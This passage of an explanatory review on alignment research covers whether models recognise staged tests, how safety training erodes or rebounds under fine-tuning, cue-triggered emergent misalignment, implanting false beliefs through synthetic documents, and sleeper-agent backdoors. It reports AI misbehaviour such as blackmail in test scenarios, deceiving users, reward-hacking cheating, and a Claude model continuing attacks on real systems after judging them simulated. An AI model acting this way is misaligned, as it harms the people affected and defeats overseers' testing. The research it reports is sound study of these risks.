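These results would be less reassuring if training had taught the models to recognise tests. A model might decline to blackmail Kyle because it suspects a test, then take a similar opportunity in real use. Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 can't have memorised the scenario, since Anthropic pretrained both before publishing it. But the emails provide a motive and a means so conveniently that a model could suspect a test without having read about the scenario. OpenAI raises the possibility that its own documents make a model better at noticing evaluations without improving its behaviour.

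The advice data is the best evidence that learning to spot traps isn't the full explanation. Transcripts of tempting scenarios should teach a model to spot a trap better than advice conversations, such as one about a power grid. Yet it took 85 million tokens of those transcripts to match 3 million tokens of advice. But a model that has learned to examine a situation carefully may also notice more signs that somebody staged it.

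More realistic tests would help. OpenAI built one from real ChatGPT conversations that reliably led models to deceive the user. It found no clear difference between model copies trained on text about good AIs and copies trained on text about bad AIs. Google DeepMind checked the realism of its simulated conversations at the start of each audit. Neither approach tests an agent with real power and a strong reason to misuse it, which is the case that matters most.

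Suspicion that a scenario is staged can also make a model behave worse. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated. A low blackmail rate in obvious fiction would not protect against such behaviour. Developers could test for this by running the same scenario with stronger and weaker signs that it is staged, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

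## Whether trained behaviour lasts

Developers test a model at one point in its training, but they or their customers often train it further. Good behaviour could fade during that training. Bad behaviour that seems to have gone could return, or could still occur in situations nobody tested.

### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that alignment is fragile because developers use so little alignment data compared with pretraining data. They treat a language model as a compression program. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a text to which the model gives probability $p$, so text that the model predicts well needs fewer bits. Lowering the next-token loss therefore compresses the training data further.

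A model of limited size can't represent every detail of its data. Suppose it has learned from a million pretraining documents and a thousand alignment documents, and must now make room for some new ones. If it fits the pretraining documents less well, so that each takes one more bit to encode, the total grows by a million bits. The same change to the alignment documents adds only a thousand bits, so the total grows least if the model fits those less well.

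Ji and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much further the model's distribution moves from dataset $D_i$ when developers add a little new data. Then, roughly,

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares a model's pretraining and post-training datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and the smaller dataset is the weaker spring. Olmo 3 had about 130 times as many tokens of pretraining data as of post-training data. If the effect is inversely proportional to dataset size, training on new data would disturb what Olmo 3 learned in post-training about 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

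That figure shouldn't be taken literally. The theorem describes a model fitted to all its data at once, so training order makes no difference. Real models are trained on the alignment data last, and LIMA's thousand examples were enough to change how a model answered almost any request. The theorem also assumes a particular shape for the distribution of responses, which Ji and colleagues call its main limitation.

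### Resistance and rebound

They first tested for resistance to alignment. They fine-tuned three base models, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards always gave the lower loss. For a small Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, but in another case the two were 0.1719 and 0.1721. Even the larger gaps are hard to interpret, because the loss on sampled text can't stay below the text's own randomness, and the earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable answers.

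In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews became negative fastest and ended up more negative than the others. If the effects of fine-tuning added up, these models should have stayed the most positive. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe answers.

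This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones fell faster at first and then levelled off. Among TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, the later ones did the same. Both ranges are narrow, and the largest model is very small by current standards, so these trends are a weak basis for predicting how leading models would behave.

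The experiment also can't cleanly separate a return to pretrained behaviour from ordinary learning, because training on negative reviews makes a model more negative whatever its pretraining was like.

### Rebound as a force

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) try to separate the two effects. They define an alignment score $S$ as the probability that the model's response to a random prompt meets some criterion, such as being safe. They estimate $S$ by having a second model judge a sample of responses.

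They then work out how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes $S$. In the simplest case, each response is a single choice and training on one response has no special effect on similar ones. The change is then proportional to $S(1-S)(R+D)$, where

$$R = -S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j b_j^2, \qquad D = \sum_i a_i p_i - \sum_j b_j p_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of response $i$ among the model's aligned responses, $b_j$ is the share of response $j$ among its non-aligned ones, and $p$ is each response's share of the new training data. The driving force $D$ measures whether the new data look more like the model's aligned responses or its non-aligned ones. The rebound force $R$ depends only on the model's current behaviour.

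The sums of squares measure how repetitive the responses are. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are safe and its unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If every safe response uses the same template, $R$ is $-0.89$. If the safe responses are also spread evenly over ten possibilities, $R$ is $-0.08$. A model that always refuses in the same words should therefore lose its good behaviour faster. The formula is symmetrical, so a badly misaligned model with repetitive answers should be just as easy to correct.

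Nothing in $R$ refers to pretraining, although the name "rebound" suggests a pull back towards it. $R$ also does not move the model by itself. If the new data are a fair sample of the model's own responses, $D$ cancels $R$ and the expected change is zero. The formula explains why one-sided, repetitive behaviour is easy to reverse, which is a narrower claim than Ji and colleagues make.

The experiments used three open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Training on unsafe data quickly reversed safety training, and training on benign data reversed misalignment within a few steps, however long the first stage had lasted. In the most informative test, Huang and colleagues made models safe using datasets of varying diversity, then trained them on general instructions mostly unrelated to safety. Models trained on repetitive answers lost their safety faster than equally safe models trained on varied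 ones. This fits the theory, though varied examples might also make safety last longer by teaching a more general lesson. The team couldn't measure the forces directly in models of this size, so they could only check for the patterns the theory predicts.

The researchers reversed each model's first-stage training until its score was back near the starting level, then trained it on the original data again in a third stage. Models with longer first-stage training relearned faster, a difference that was not visible in their scores after the reversal. This held for safety, misalignment and the tone of film reviews. A model that no longer misbehaves in tests may therefore learn the behaviour more easily than one that never had it.

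### Answers lost and gained

Those experiments deliberately pushed models in opposite directions. Ordinary post-training usually doesn't, so it may erase much less. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a training stage on about 100 sets of questions. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong (forgetting) and from wrong to right (backward transfer) separately, because average accuracy shows only the net change. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, for example, a model may have started getting 15% of the questions wrong and another 5% right.

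Some of these changes come from guessing. With $k$ options per question and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, the expected share of right-to-wrong changes due to luck is

$$\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}).$$

In the example, with four options, this comes to 2%, which leaves 13% as real forgetting. The table gives the corrected results, where "moderate" means roughly 10% to 20% of questions.

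| Training stage | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate in most subjects | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest for culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Moderate to high, mainly in mathematics and logic |
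| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
| The same, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Harmon and colleagues note that earlier studies often found severe forgetting, and suspect that those studies' training setups differed from common practice. Larger models generally forgot less after the first two kinds of training.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. When asked who the president was, a model trained on code might put the answer inside a program, and worked examples in the prompt partly fixed this. One mathematics model did worse in every subject, mainly because it ignored instructions and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. The base models also got worked examples while the instruction-tuned ones did not, which could explain some of the gains and losses. Much of what the study counts may therefore be a change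 in how models answer a plain question, as the selection view would predict. The study measured knowledge and reasoning, so it provides little evidence about whether honesty or caution lasts.

### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Further training can also leave a behaviour in place but confine it to certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. All three worked on the eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then asked the questions again with a cue from the training data.

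| Training | Model | Without cue | With cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions | The sea or fishing |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as a Python string |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | Answer as a Python string |
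| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% | Answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% | Question presented as class material |

When the cue was present, the models gave misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code or fish. This makes the security-class control in the original work on emergent misalignment less reassuring than it first seemed, although GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time in the same test. Later fine-tuning on ordinary chats worked best of the three repairs. It left a misalignment rate of 0.41%, which is small but above the original model's rate of zero, and most of it came from two questions.

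Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its loss on insecure code either by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only when the prompt looks like a coding task. Training on ordinary chats discourages the first solution but not the second. On the character view, the model has learned to play one character in most conversations and another when the prompt looks like a coding task.

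Inoculation prompting had a similar side effect. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

The cues that bring a behaviour back can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the training data would normally lead a model to identify as Hitler when a question used a particular format. The inoculation prompt used in training told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After this training, most copies of the model did not claim to be Hitler when there was no system prompt. When given the inoculation prompt, they claimed to be Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Telling the model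 *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some copies. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer such cues.

Two changes made inoculation safer. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong trivia answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In a separate test, adding written reasoning to DeepSeek-V3.1's training data reduced misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1%. With the reasoning removed, the rate was still only 6.3%, so the reasoning itself explains only part of the improvement. Both changes make the training more like the reinforcement learning in which Anthropic uses inoculation, but the team did not test full reinforcement learning.

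### What a clean test result means

Suppose a model answers each of eight questions 100 times without one misaligned answer. Its true rate of misaligned answers to those questions is very probably below 0.4%. Now suppose that one real request in 10,000 resembles the bad training data, and that the model misbehaves on 22% of those. A test on 800 random real requests would produce no misaligned answers about 98% of the time, but a service that handles a million requests a day would give about 22 of them.

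The film-review classifier had the same problem with kettle reviews. But the cues come from the training data, which developers have, so they can write test questions that borrow its formats, subjects and instructions. Outside testers usually can't do this because they don't have the data. A broader set of general questions would help less, because a tester who hadn't seen the recipes wouldn't think to mention fishing.

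Tests of good behaviour need the same caution, because a model that learned honesty from chat transcripts may be honest only when its input looks like a chat.

### Facts taught by documents

Trained behaviour can also fail to last if a model abandons what it learned as soon as someone questions it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they fine-tuned a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if it were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they gave the original model a persuasive system prompt asserting the same fact.

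Prompting and document training both made the model use most of the facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The researchers then challenged the model, either by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, or by having another model argue against the fact for four rounds. The prompted model often gave in, while the document-trained models mostly kept defending the fact and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. More reasoning time made little difference, and models switched sides in at most 10% of their reasoning traces.

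Training was much less effective at implanting claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The lower the probability the original model assigned to a false claim, the less well training implanted it. This probability explained around 60% of the variation on most tests. Claims about recent events were easiest to implant, especially events after the model's pretraining data ended, because the model had little or no existing knowledge to overwrite.

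Contrary evidence was more effective than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed, true account, the document-trained models often abandoned the false fact. The original model was also strongly swayed by a search result supporting the false version, so this doesn't show that the trained belief was shallow. Models seem to defer to authoritative text in their context whatever they learned before. Either way, developers face the problem that an agent that browses the web may soon read something that overrides its training.

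A notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was false made little difference to whether the model believed the fact afterwards, except for the least plausible facts. But when Slocum and colleagues trained on chats whose system prompt told the model to *pretend* that the fact was true, the model didn't believe it afterwards. The character view explains this well, because pretending is evidence about a role the Assistant is playing, not about what it believes.

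Training a model on a false fact can do more harm if the model still believes the true one afterwards. In experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, among models trained simply to assert the false fact, misalignment rose almost linearly with how much the models still believed the true fact after training (a correlation of 0.96, leaving out one exception).

Prompts can come closer to the effect of document training if a model is first trained to use them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a tag at the start. They then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model treated these as its own knowledge 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model.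 But when challenged, it abandoned the facts more often than models trained on documents about the fact itself.

### Traits that survive further training

Some trained traits are hard to remove. Dubiński and colleagues cite 2024 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave maliciously when given a trigger. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became misaligned. RLHF on chat prompts then removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents.

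These results seem to contradict the rebound experiments largely because the later training differed in what it covered. Rebound occurred when new data directly opposed a behaviour, or when the behaviour was repetitive and easy to dislodge. The sleeper agents' behaviour appeared only with a trigger, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' chat training didn't cover agentic tasks. Reinforcement learning has little effect on behaviour that its prompts never bring out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the formula from Huang and colleagues also allows unrelated data to weaken a behaviour.

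There is less evidence about *wanted* traits. The gains from Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded similar behaviour, while the models in *It's Just a Small Weapon* learned to break their rules when training rewarded them for it. Neither result shows what happens to honesty during a long run of reinforcement learning on code or mathematics that doesn't reward or punish it. If wanted traits follow the same pattern as unwanted ones, honesty might last best in situations the training doesn't cover, and a developer would have to test it separately in the coding tasks the model was trained on.
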